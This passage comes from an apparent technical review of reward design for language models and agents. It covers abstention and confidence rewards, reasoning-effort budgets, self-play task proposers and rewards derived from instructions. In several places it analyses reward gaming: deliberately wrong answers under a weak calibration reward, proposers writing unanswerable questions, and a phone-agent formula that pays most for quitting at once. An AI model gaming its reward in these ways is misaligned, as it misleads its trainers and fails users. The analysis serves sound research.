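where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is smallest on average when q equals the true success probability p. The model has no option to refuse, so it cannot drift into silence.

If the weight α is too low, a model can gain by answering wrongly on purpose. With α = 0, a model that reports its confidence honestly earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.79 at p = 0.3. It could earn 1 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) uses what amounts to α = 1. Honest reporting then earns 1 + p², which is always better than answering wrongly on purpose, but the advantage is tiny for very hard questions, only 0.0004 at p = 0.02. Che and colleagues therefore recommend an α above 1 and use 2 in their experiments.

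With this reward, the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. A separate component read the model's confidence from its internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can state that confidence in words. Che and colleagues cite evidence that the confidence a model states reflects its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

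Wei and colleagues note that a model trained to report confidence still answers every question, including those it can't answer. Withholding answers whose reported confidence falls below a threshold addresses this, and the threshold can differ between users without further training. He and colleagues note that a model trained to abstain under a fixed penalty generally has to be retrained or replaced when there is a change in how harmful errors are.

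The same distinction applies to Kalai and colleagues' case for penalising errors in evaluations. Their argument concerns how people score models, and a penalty can measure usefulness fairly even if it makes a poor training reward. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark that deducts a point for every wrong answer. At least 33 of the more than 36 leading models tested scored below zero, so a model that always declined would have beaten those models. Training them directly on the benchmark's score could push them towards always declining, at least if they use a sharp confidence threshold to decide whether to answer, as Che and colleagues assume.

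### Training the model or selecting its answers

Under the threshold approach, it may be possible to leave the answering model unchanged and train only a separate selector that decides which answers to release. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3 14B to compare this with training the answering model itself. For a required confidence t, a correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0.

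They trained the answering model by reinforcement learning in four ways, with three runs of each, to test whether larger groups, a mixture of thresholds for each question, or a reward that followed the requested threshold would help. For the selector, they sampled four answers to each of 2,000 training questions and trained a copy of the model to predict which were correct. For the baseline, which took less compute, they asked the original model whether its own answer was true and used 500 further questions to convert the strength of its "True" response into a probability.

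On TriviaQA's trivia questions, the selector released answers to more questions than the baseline did (30.9 per cent compared with 20.2 per cent), and a smaller share of its released answers were wrong (14.5 per cent compared with 23.0 per cent). These figures combine results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which appeared in the reinforcement-learning runs. None of the changes to reinforcement learning consistently improved results.

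This favours selection under a small training budget, but Terven and colleagues trained the selector on all 2,000 questions and used 504 for reinforcement learning. They also note that TruthRL used different data, settings and judging, so its gains aren't directly comparable. A method from He and colleagues trains the model itself to follow explicit confidence targets, with no separate selector, and they report that its calibration is competitive.

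The selector was trained only on TriviaQA and did not transfer well. On a second dataset, Natural Questions, it beat the baseline on average across the two thresholds but still scored lower than a system that declined every question.

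## Setting effort and task difficulty by the agent's success rate

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers usually measure its length in tokens (words or parts of words), and each token takes time and computing power to generate. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning models that produce over 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?"

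Some of the methods above use a model's success rate on a question to decide whether to reward abstention. The rate can also indicate how long the model should work, but a low rate doesn't show whether more reasoning would help. A model that solves a problem in 2 of 16 attempts may well reach the answer by reasoning longer, while one that can't solve it at any length should stop at once. A method that treats the success rate only as a measure of difficulty will allow the most reasoning on problems the model can't solve.

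In *Nice Fold or Hero Call*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this waste in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model. They ran it 16 times on each problem in Omni-Math, an olympiad-level mathematics benchmark. They called a problem easy if all 16 attempts succeeded, worthy if between 1 and 15 did, and unsolvable if none did. The model spent nearly as many tokens on the unsolvable problems as on the worthy ones. Whether a problem counts as unsolvable depends on the model as well as the problem, since a stronger model, or the same model after more training, might solve it.

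### How Budget-Efficient Thinking rewards effort

Zhou and colleagues' method, Budget-Efficient Thinking (BET), treats reasoning as an investment. The aim is to maximise the average, over all problems, of

s·r − (1 − s)·φ(c) − αc,

where s is the model's probability of solving the problem, r is the value of a correct solution, c is the average number of tokens used, φ(c) is a penalty for failed attempts that grows with their length, and α is the price of a token. When s is close to zero, only the two costs remain, so the model should stop early. Otherwise, longer reasoning is worthwhile for as long as it raises s by enough to cover its cost.

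The model has to choose how much effort to use before s or c is known. BET therefore has it start each response by predicting its chance of success and declaring a token budget. During training, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt's reward is the sum of three parts.

The first part covers the result:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 |
| Wrong answer | −0.2 × the share of the maximum length used |
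| Abstention, when no response in the group is correct | 0.1 |
| Abstention, when at least one response is correct | −0.8 |

The next part is a bonus for short correct solutions, which applies only when more than 20 per cent of the attempts succeed. Let c\* be the average length of the shortest 30 per cent of the correct attempts. A correct solution of length c earns an extra 0.3 × (1 − c/c\*) if it is shorter than c\*. For example, if c\* is 4,000 tokens, a correct solution of 3,000 tokens earns an extra 0.075. Longer correct solutions get no bonus and no penalty.

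The last part rewards accurate predictions. If any attempt succeeds, the model loses 0.1 times the error in its predicted success rate and 0.2 times the error in its declared budget, measured against the target c\*. The budget error counts double when the declared budget is too small, because that may cut off useful reasoning. If every attempt fails, the model loses 0.2 times its predicted success rate and 0.1 times its declared budget, so setting both to zero avoids the penalty.

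Before this training, Zhou and colleagues taught the model to imitate 20,000 examples of short solutions, long solutions and immediate abstentions. They also guarded against the kind of collapse described in the previous section. If all 16 responses to a problem would be abstentions, the training procedure picks one at random and makes the model attempt the problem in that response.

### What the method saved

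Zhou and colleagues trained three models on mathematics and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks and three that covered science or logic. Token use fell by 54 per cent on average. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points, even though abstentions counted as wrong.

On Omni-Math, BET cut Qwen3-4B's token use on unsolvable problems by about 92 per cent. The trained model abstained 85.7 per cent of the time on problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. It almost never abstained on problems that the original had solved more than 20 per cent of the time. The table compares BET with a uniform length penalty and with DR.SAF, which adjusts its incentives to the group's success rate but has no option to abstain. The first three columns give token use as a share of the original model's.

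| | Easy | Worthy | Unsolvable | Net change in worthy problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform length penalty | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.81 | −47 |
| DR.SAF | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.76 | −3 |
| BET | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.08 | +48 |

The reward for abstaining is necessary for this pattern but not sufficient. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, the model soon stopped abstaining, and its token use on unsolvable problems returned to 99 per cent of the original level. When they kept it but removed the reward for accurate success predictions, accurate budgets or both, token use on unsolvable problems was still at least 84 per cent of the original level. The model apparently has to learn to recognise a hopeless problem before the reward for abandoning it has much effect. Removing the bonus for short solutions barely changed accuracy on Omni-Math but raised average token use from 3,800 to 6,200.

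### Problems the model solves only rarely

If the model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, all 16 attempts fail with probability 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.44. BET therefore labels the problem unsolvable nearly half the time, and then rewards the model for giving up on it.

Zhou and colleagues reply that such a problem has a low expected return anyway. With their numbers, a full-length attempt earns 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.2 = −0.14 on average, less than the 0.1 reward for a justified abstention. They also point out that the label can change, because the procedure samples new attempts from the current model at every training step, and a single success changes the reward for abstaining to a penalty.

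They checked the labels by taking more attempts on four benchmarks. Of the problems still unsolved after 8 attempts, 19.3 per cent were solved at least once in the next 8. Of those still unsolved after 16, only 0.43 per cent were. A problem with a 5 per cent success rate has a 34 per cent chance of being solved at least once in 8 further attempts, so at most about 1 in 80 of the problems labelled unsolvable could have had a success rate that high. The drop from 19.3 to 0.43 is oddly steep, though. If attempts are independent, it implies that the problems first solved between the ninth and sixteenth attempts had an average success rate of about 40 per cent. A problem with that success rate would remain unsolved after 8 attempts less than 2 per cent of the time, so such problems would have to be very common to explain the figures.

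The reward also encourages attempts at rarely solved problems more than the figure of 0.44 suggests, at least while the model keeps trying. Suppose the other 15 responses to the 5 per cent problem are all attempts. Abstaining then earns 0.1 if they all fail and −0.8 otherwise, for an average of 0.9 × 0.95¹⁵ − 0.8 = −0.38, so attempting is better, at −0.14. If only one of the other responses is an attempt, abstaining is better, at 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.055. The model may therefore learn to attempt or abstain depending on how often it attempts such problems at the start. The imitation stage pushes it towards abstaining, because Zhou and colleagues turned every problem that the original model failed in a single attempt into an abstention example. A problem with a 5 per cent success rate had a 95 per cent chance of becoming one.

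The forced attempt does little to get a model that has learned to abstain to try again. With 15 abstentions and one attempt, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives each abstention an advantage of +0.26 if the attempt fails and −0.26 if it succeeds, whatever the size of the penalty. If we ignore the small rewards for accurate predictions, training keeps encouraging abstention until the forced attempt succeeds more than half the time. In the experiments, the model did learn to attempt most solvable problems. On Omni-Math problems that the original Qwen3-4B had solved at least once, its abstention rate fell from 9.3 to 0.7 per cent during reinforcement learning. However, many of those problems had success rates well above 5 per cent, so the result is weak evidence about problems the model very rarely solves.

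How much a user loses when the model gives up depends on how much they value a solution. BET assigns every correct solution a value of 1. If a user values the solution to the 5 per cent problem at V, a full-length attempt is worth more than a justified abstention when 0.05V − 0.19 > 0.1, which means V must be above 5.8. A mathematician with an unsolved problem and an automatic proof checker could easily value a solution that highly. They could also run the model many times, and 100 attempts would include at least one success with probability 0.994. The user loses that chance if the model has learned to abstain, but the loss hardly shows in benchmark results because benchmarks score one answer at a time. Lowering the reward for abstaining from 0.1 to 0.02 raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2025, a difficult competition, from 64.7 to 66.7 per cent, and its token use from 6,100 to 9,400. The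 developer sets this reward during training, so the same setting applies to every user.

### Length penalties scaled by success

The adaptive length penalty proposed by Xiang and colleagues has no option to abstain. If an attempt uses n tokens and the model solves the question in a share p of K attempts, the reward is

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × n × max(p, 1/K).

The published formula does not make clear whether n is the length of the response or a constant, but only the length would give the model a reason to be brief. Xiang and colleagues used β = 10⁻⁷. With K = 16, a response of 10,000 tokens would lose 0.001 on a question the model always solves and a sixteenth of that on one it never solves. The penalty is therefore smallest for the questions that BET would have the model abandon. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) goes further and applies no length penalty until the group's accuracy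 reaches a threshold.

Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematical reasoning model, for 100 steps. Its token use fell by about half with little loss of accuracy. After training, it used only 21 per cent of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems, and it used 5.35 times as many tokens on a hard problem as on an easy one, up from 2.41 times before training. Its token use fell on hard problems too, by about half on the hardest benchmark.

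GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates the explanation of these results. When all attempts at a question succeed, or all fail, their rewards differ only because of the length penalty, and the division scales these tiny differences up to full strength. In principle, the method therefore encourages brevity as strongly on questions the model never solves as on those it always solves, even though the formula gives the penalty a smaller weight on the unsolved ones. When some attempts succeed and others fail, the difference in reward between right and wrong answers far outweighs the penalty.

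Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, offer a bonus for brevity instead of a penalty for length. Before each pass through the training data, a reference model makes several attempts at each question. Let p be the share it solves and m its average length in tokens. The new model can answer directly or reason first, and its reward is

V × (1 + λb) − 0.9p,

where V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the maximum bonus. For a direct answer, λ = 1. For an answer with reasoning of length n, λ = exp(−0.9p × n/m), which gives the following shares of the maximum bonus:

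| Reference model's success rate | Half its average length | Its average length | Twice its average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Brevity therefore matters more on questions that are easy for the reference model. Shim and colleagues standardise rewards across questions instead of within each group, so small differences in length don't get the exaggerated weight they have under GRPO. However, a wrong answer gets the same reward at any length, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to stop early on a question it can't solve.

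They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 competition problems. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one of three sampled answers was correct, and then the average number of tokens per answer. AIME is the competition mentioned above, and GSM-Plus contains altered versions of school arithmetic problems.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
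| Starting model | 46.0%, 14,195 | 32.0%, 12,616 | 79.4%, 590 |
| DeepScaleR (ordinary training on the same dataset) | 58.0%, 8,473 | 39.3%, 8,074 | 85.4%, 1,358 |
| When2Think | 56.0%, 10,236 | 40.0%, 9,549 | 85.7%, 1,052 |

Shim and colleagues emphasise that When2Think scored 10 points higher on AIME 2024 than the starting model while using 27.9 per cent fewer tokens. But DeepScaleR did about as well on both AIME tests with even fewer tokens, so the gain may come mostly from the extra training in mathematics. When2Think's advantage over DeepScaleR is on the easier GSM-Plus, where it used 23 per cent fewer tokens, although both used far more than the starting model. A version with 7 billion parameters used more tokens on AIME after training than before, which Shim and colleagues take as a sign that allocating effort well doesn't always mean shorter answers.

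### Rewarding a model for setting its own tasks

The success rate can also guide the choice of tasks. In self-play training, a language model acts as both a proposer, which sets tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. The solver gets a reward for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on the share p of attempts that succeed, because the solver learns little from tasks that are too easy or too hard for it.

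*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a reward of 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate on the task. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward, except that the proposer gets nothing for a task the solver never solves.

| Share of attempts that succeed | 1 − p | 1 − p only if p is above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
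| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two rewards differ only when p = 0, where the difference is as large as possible. Under 1 − p, the proposer gets the highest reward for an impossible task.

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as highest for tasks of moderate difficulty, whereas the table shows it highest for tasks that the solver only just manages. Both descriptions are partly right, because p is only an estimate. If the solver's true success rate is s and it makes eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is (1 − s) − (1 − s)⁸, where (1 − s)⁸ is the chance that every attempt fails. This average is only 0.07 at s = 0.01, because the solver usually fails all eight attempts. It peaks at 0.65 when s is about 0.26, then falls to 0.50 at s = 0.5. With 16 attempts, the peak moves to about s = 0.17, so the number of attempts affects how hard the proposer's tasks should be.

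### Keeping impossible tasks out

Lu and colleagues recognised that a proposer could exploit the reward of 1 − p by writing questions with wrong answers attached. They train agents that answer questions by searching for information, and they screen each question before the proposer can earn anything from it:

1. The proposer receives a known answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that should lead to that answer.
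2. Simple rules reject questions that are empty, very short or contain the answer, and those written without any searching.
3. The solver tries to answer the question without searching, using the documents that the proposer found. Some unrelated documents are mixed in. If the solver gets the answer wrong, the procedure discards the question.
4. The solver attempts each remaining question several times with its own searches, and the proposer earns 1 − p.

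If a question passes the screen, the solver can recognise its answer once it has the right documents. If the solver then fails every time, it has probably failed to find those documents. The screen doesn't ensure that the solver can find them, so the proposer can still earn the full reward for a question so far beyond the solver's ability that the solver learns nothing from it.

Zhao and colleagues use programming tasks, which are easier to check. In one type, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the solver has to predict the output. A computer first runs the program, rejects it if it fails, and otherwise records its output as the correct answer. The proposer gets no reward for tasks the solver never solves (p = 0), which discourages valid tasks that are too hard. The resulting models scored an average of 1.8 points higher across coding and mathematics than earlier models trained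 on examples that people had selected.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) suggests that checking each program by running it matters more than the exact reward. Its experiments covered seven combinations of proposer reward, solver reward and filtering, on Python programs and on a small artificial language. Without the filter that runs each program, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward tested. It collapsed faster when the proposer's reward was based on verified answers but the solver's was not than when neither was.

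Other systems discard or rewrite tasks with extreme success rates. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) keeps only tasks that the solver completes in one to seven of eight attempts, and draws half of its training tasks from those completed once or twice. In *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites any task whose success rate falls below 0.2 or rises above 0.8. This model receives a summary of the solver's mistakes, so it can add a hint where one would help. An easier version replaces the original only if its success rate is higher than the original's but still below 0.8. On a household text game, this adjustment raised accuracy from 55.6 to 60.2 per cent on familiar kinds of task. Wang and colleagues also train the model that judges individual steps, and they show that extreme tasks harm it too, because its training examples are then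 almost all failures or almost all successes.

A task can also remain useful at p = 0 if the solver gets credit for partial progress. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) has the proposer divide tasks into subtasks and rewards the solver for each one it completes. By the end of training, about 22 per cent of attempts earned no reward, compared with 39 per cent without subtasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) questions whether to rely on success rates at all, and rewards the proposer according to where a task moves the solver.

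*MORE* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines self-proposed tasks with control over effort. The system groups similar tasks and keeps a running success rate for each group, updated to 0.8 times the old rate plus 0.2 times the latest result. The third of the groups with the lowest rates count as hard and get a larger allowance for long reasoning. The allowances follow the lengths of recent correct answers, so they change as the model improves. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 60.1 per cent across coding, mathematics and general reasoning, compared with 56.9 for Zhao and colleagues' method, though the *MORE* model also had supervised training on about 10,800 examples. Because the ranking is relative, a third of the groups count as hard even if the model solves nearly everything. Tasks it never solves fall into the same third. The model can choose between a direct answer, short reasoning,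 long reasoning and code, but it can't decline a task.

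## Turning an instruction into a graded reward

Some instructions specify an end state. An arrangement of blocks either satisfies "put the red block to the left of the blue one" or doesn't, regardless of who asked or which robot moved the blocks. Other instructions specify a degree, and whether a result satisfies them can depend on the agent's abilities or the user's preferences. A robot that takes 60 seconds has obeyed "as fast as you can" if 60 seconds is its best possible time, but not if it could have finished in 40. Whether a room is "tidy enough for guests" depends on the host's standards.

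A reward that subtracts a small amount for every second works for "as fast as you can" without containing any information about ability, because each robot maximises it by going as fast as it can. Checking whether the robot obeyed does require knowing its best time. "Tidy enough" is harder to specify because the reward has to stop rising once the room meets the user's standard, or the robot will keep tidying past that point, and the designer can't work out that standard from facts about the robot.

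### Learning the reward from finished examples

Even for end states, writing a program that recognises success can be laborious. "Build an L-like shape from red blocks" has a great many correct results. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, replaced the program with a reward model that learns from examples. Their method, AGILE, trains this model and a policy together in a grid world of blocks:

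1. The policy receives an instruction c and acts for 30 steps. The system stores the states it passes through, together with c.
2. The reward model learns to output D(c, s), the probability that state s is a goal state for c. It should give high values to a fixed set of example goal states and low values to the policy's stored states.
3. The policy earns 1 at every step where D(c, s) is above 0.5 and 0 at every other step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it.

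In step 2, the model minimises the average of −log D(c, g) over example goal states g, plus the average of −log(1 − D(c, s)) over the policy's states s. As the policy improves, more of its states are correct, but the model is still trained to reject them. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore discard the 75 per cent of the policy's states that the model rates highest and use the rest as counterexamples. When they discarded fewer, training was faster at first, but performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps.

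The policy succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time on 990 instructions about the relative positions of objects. A policy trained on a hand-written reward, with an extra prediction task to help it learn, reached 99.9 per cent. AGILE did equally well on instructions it had never seen in training, but its best results took more than 100,000 examples. With 8,000, it reached only 60 per cent. A second task, building shapes, had no hand-written reward, so people judged the results of 200 attempts. The agent built the right shape 92 per cent of the time when the grid held only the four blocks it needed, and 24 per cent when it also held four blocks of another colour.

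The reward model takes states but not actions as input, so it should remain valid if the agent's abilities change. To test this, Bahdanau and colleagues made red squares immovable after training. Success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98 to 52 per cent. Training the policy further with the reward model frozen raised it to 69.3 per cent. The frozen reward model was still useful for training a less capable agent, although a few of the instructions had probably become impossible.

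Bahdanau and colleagues restrict the method to commands that define a set of acceptable end states, so a state that barely qualifies earns the same reward as an excellent one. The examples also fix one meaning for each word. "Above" could describe any higher position on the grid, but Bahdanau and colleagues counted only the square immediately above, and the reward model learned that meaning. If the examples came from several people with different ideas of "tidy", the model would blend those ideas into one standard, as a pooled reward does.

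### Weighing the instruction against the robot's abilities

A language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that can't operate one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed this with SayCan, a system that gives a robot a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table", and scores each of them by

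relevance to the instruction × chance of success from the current state.

A skill's relevance is the probability that a language model gives to the skill's description as the next step. The chance of success comes from a value function trained with a reward of 1 for completing the skill and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the average return under such a reward is the probability of success. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, adds it to the list of steps taken, and scores all the skills again until "done" has the highest score.

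Suppose the language model rates the vacuum cleaner as twice as relevant to the spill as the sponge. One robot can hardly use a vacuum cleaner, and another is good at it.

| | Relevance | First robot: success, score | Second robot: success, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the vacuum cleaner | 0.6 | 0.05, 0.03 | 0.8, 0.48 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9, 0.27 | 0.9, 0.27 |

With the same instruction and language model, the first robot fetches the sponge, even though that is the less relevant choice, and the second vacuums.

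Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. Human raters judged whether the robot had chosen the right sequence of skills and whether it had carried out the instruction.

| | Right plan | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, where the skills were trained | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Relevance alone, without chances of success | 67% | not tested |

The success estimates helped most on instructions where the right plan depends on the current situation, such as when the robot is already holding the can it has to deliver. They raised the share of right plans on those instructions from 18 to 64 per cent, though there were only 11 of them. Across all instructions, the share of wrong plans fell by half, from 33 to 16 per cent. Ahn and colleagues write that linking the language model to the robot's abilities nearly doubles performance, but the overall planning figures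 don't show that.

Estimating a skill's chance of success helps only if the robot has another skill that could do the job. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for using a drawer, the robot planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but completed only a third of them, because its movements failed and it had no other skill for opening a drawer. Multiplying the relevance and success estimates also treats every failure as worth zero, so a dropped glass counts the same as a missed grasp. The resulting score reflects what the user wants only through the relevance estimate, which is the same for everyone who types the same words.

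### Having a language model write the reward

Language models can also write a reward as a piece of code. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, use this for preferences about how an agent does a long task, such as "deliver all supplies of one type before switching to another". A reward that depends only on the current state and action often can't express this preference, for the reason Abel and colleagues gave: it has no memory of what the agent did before. Qian and colleagues therefore split the reward in two:

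- a high-level reward, which depends on the subtask just finished, the current state and the subtask the agent chooses next
- a low-level reward, which depends on the state, the current subtask and the action.

The high-level reward can penalise switching from food to medicine while food remains. The low-level reward can penalise going near a stool, but only when the agent is carrying an egg.

The language model, GPT-4o, receives a description of the task, parts of the simulator's code and the preference in plain English. It writes eight candidate rewards per trial. The system discards those that don't run and adds each of the others to the ordinary task reward to train agents. It then keeps the agents that still complete the task. When Qian and colleagues asked for an undivided reward instead, the model often invented variables to stand in for the history it didn't have access to.

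In the human study, 30 participants watched videos of agents and rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent followed a written preference. Half of the participants saw a rescue task and half saw a cooking task.

| | Undivided reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finish one type of supply first | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue task overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Chop ingredients in a given order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

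Ratings were similar for a safety rule about avoiding hazardous zones while carrying supplies, which an undivided reward can express. An undivided reward can also express the chopping order in principle, but only one of the undivided candidates did so, because the code had to work out from raw coordinates which ingredient the agent was chopping. The participants judged how well the agents followed preferences that the researchers had written, so the study shows that the agents followed the sentences but not that the sentences captured what any of the participants wanted.

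A sentence also leaves out how much the preference matters. Suppose the agent loses 2 points of task reward by going around the stool. A penalty of 1 for passing close to it changes nothing, but a penalty of 3 makes the agent take the detour. "Avoid the stool" doesn't specify which penalty is right, so the language model picks the number, guided only by the approximate size of the task reward and some general advice.

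Users can settle such amounts by adjusting the behaviour they see. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (2022), Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati train a model to recognise attributes such as the softness or speed of a movement, using clips ordered by how strongly they show each attribute. The user then watches the agent and asks for more or less of an attribute until the behaviour is right. On four tasks with nine attributes, this took about ten rounds of feedback, less than a tenth of what methods based on plain comparisons needed. The user doesn't have to state a number, but can adjust only the attributes the model has already learned.

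### Scoring progress and quality

For agents that operate phones and computers, developers often have a language model judge each attempt. vivo AI Lab (2026), in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, describes an agent that carries out spoken-style requests on real phones. The judge decides how many sub-goals a task requires (N), how many of them the agent reached (n) and how many steps it took (T). The reward is

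0.5 × n/N + 0.5 × N/T.

The first half measures progress, and the other half is meant to measure quality by penalising detours. The example is a task with six necessary sub-goals that each need one step. The last column shows the result if quality can't exceed 1.

| Attempt | n | T | Reward as printed | Quality capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct success | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Roundabout success | 6 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
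| Half the task, with detours | 3 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half the task, then stops | 3 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Gives up at the first step | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

As printed, the formula gives the highest reward for giving up at once, because N/T grows as the attempt gets shorter, whether or not the agent achieved anything. The developers may well have capped the ratio in practice, since their agent clearly didn't learn to quit. But even with a cap, an efficient half-finished attempt scores 0.75 and a roundabout success scores 0.67, although most users would prefer the success. Rewarding quality only when the agent completes the task would lower the half-finished attempt's score to 0.25.

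vivo AI Lab's benchmark metric is stricter than this training reward. It gives no credit for partial completion, because the lab considers a mostly completed task worthless to the user. Partial credit is still useful in training because it lets GRPO distinguish between attempts that all fail.

The judge also rates each step as necessary (+1), harmless but useless (0) or harmful (−1). Training standardises these ratings within each attempt, so they average zero over its steps. The standardised ratings can discourage the step that ended an attempt too early, but they don't make a finished attempt worth more than an abandoned one.

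The judge's reliability also matters. An early version made one overall judgement and passed any attempt that met at least one of several conditions. The developers replaced this with a list of specific conditions that must all hold, tied each to a particular screenshot, and had the judge assess every attempt five times. With the reward's definition unchanged, the trained agent's success rate rose from 72.5 to 77.4 per cent. The experiment changed the conditions and the number of judgements together, so it doesn't show which helped more.

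### Completing the goal without following the instruction

An agent can finish a task and still ignore the user's instructions about how to do it. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) measured task completion and instruction-following separately. They collected about 500 "skills", which are files of reusable instructions for an agent, such as which commands to use or which steps to take in what order. They used these to generate about 1,000 tasks, each with two hidden scoring lists of 100 points.

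One task asks the agent to repair a script that uses outdated commands for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The goal list checks, for instance, that the script downloads the right model to the right folder. The instruction list checks that it logs in only through a stored token and uses the new command throughout. The table gives average scores for four of the 19 set-ups tested, all with access to the skill.

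| | Goal completion | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.5 | 88.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 97.2 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5 | 79.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.0 | 60.1 |

The top and bottom models differ by 5.5 points on completion and by 27.9 on following the instructions, so a reward based only on completion would hardly distinguish them. Without the skill, Opus 4.8 scored 59.8 on instruction following, about the same as Kimi K2.6 scored when it had been given the instructions.

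Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge, and it comes from the same company as the top-scoring model. Shaposhnikov and colleagues work for Tessl, whose registry supplied the list of skills. They acknowledge that their goals may have been too easy for the strongest models, which would shrink the differences in completion. Even so, a gap of nearly 28 points is too large for a slight bias in the judge to explain.

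How much reward to give for each list depends on the user. Someone running a script once may not care which login method it uses, while a company that has to maintain the script probably does. Shaposhnikov and colleagues report a weighted average of the two scores but note that the right weighting depends on the use. Fixed weights build one user's priorities into the reward. The alternative is to learn the weights from each user or group.

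### Building the criteria from the task

Writing scoring lists by hand for every request would defeat the purpose of automation. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) generates them from the task. The tasks are office work, such as reconciling spreadsheets or drafting reports, where many results are acceptable.

1. Three language models read the task and draft a list of what a good result requires. They then revise it after seeing three initial attempts.
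2. The system divides the list into tests, which a result passes or fails, and graded criteria, which it meets fully, partly or not at all.
3. It attaches a repeatable check to each item, either code or a judgement by a model that must first locate the evidence. If a weekly report gives a completion rate of 92 per cent and the source rows give 78, the check records both figures and fails the report.
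4. It tries the checks on good results, results with deliberate errors and near misses. It accepts a repair only if the repair fixes a failure without losing any case that the checks already judged correctly.
5. It freezes the criteria, and the agent uses them to revise its work and to choose between versions.

The system updates the criteria only between rounds, so a higher score within a round reflects a change in the work and not in the standard.

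Feng and colleagues tested whether the criteria track real quality by comparing them with the hidden graders of two benchmarks. They took pairs of results that the grader had ranked and counted how often the criteria did not reverse the order. This was true of 82.3 per cent of pairs for WorkBuddy Bench Office, which has 50 tasks, and 80.5 per cent for Claw-Eval, which has 104.

This measure doesn't count a tie as a reversal, so criteria that gave every result the same score would reach 100 per cent. On tasks that Feng and colleagues class as distinguishable, the figures are slightly higher, at 84.7 and 81.7 per cent. The criteria may have been built with some of the compared results in view, so agreement could be lower on new ones. The labels treated as correct in step 4 come from language models whose accuracy Feng and colleagues didn't measure, and the rule against losing earlier agreement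 protects wrong labels as well as right ones.

The table shows the effect on the finished work by comparing an agent that saw only the task with the version that the full system selected. "Consistent" means the agent passed the task in all three rounds or runs.

| | Average score | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy, task only | 81.1 | 45.0% |
| WorkBuddy, selected | 82.2 | 54.0% |
| Claw-Eval, task only | 89.4 | 78.4% |
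| Claw-Eval, selected | 91.5 | 83.7% |

The gain in average score on WorkBuddy could be due to chance. Always delivering the revised version, without any selection, gave more consistent results on both benchmarks (56.0 and 87.5 per cent), though with slightly lower average scores. The full system also makes many more model calls than a single attempt, and Feng and colleagues did not run a comparison at equal compute.

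They did not use the criteria to train a model. Training would require converting the list of judgements into one number, and the system leaves that conversion unspecified by design because the right one depends on which failures the user minds most. A model in training would also have far more chances to find weaknesses in the checks than an agent that makes at most two revisions.

### When the instruction cannot be carried out

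None of the rewards described so far gives an agent a good reason to report that a task is impossible. On an impossible task, AGILE gives no reward whatever the agent does, so stopping and trying forever are equally good. SayCan compares skills with each other but not with a minimum score, so it picks an action even when every skill is hopeless.

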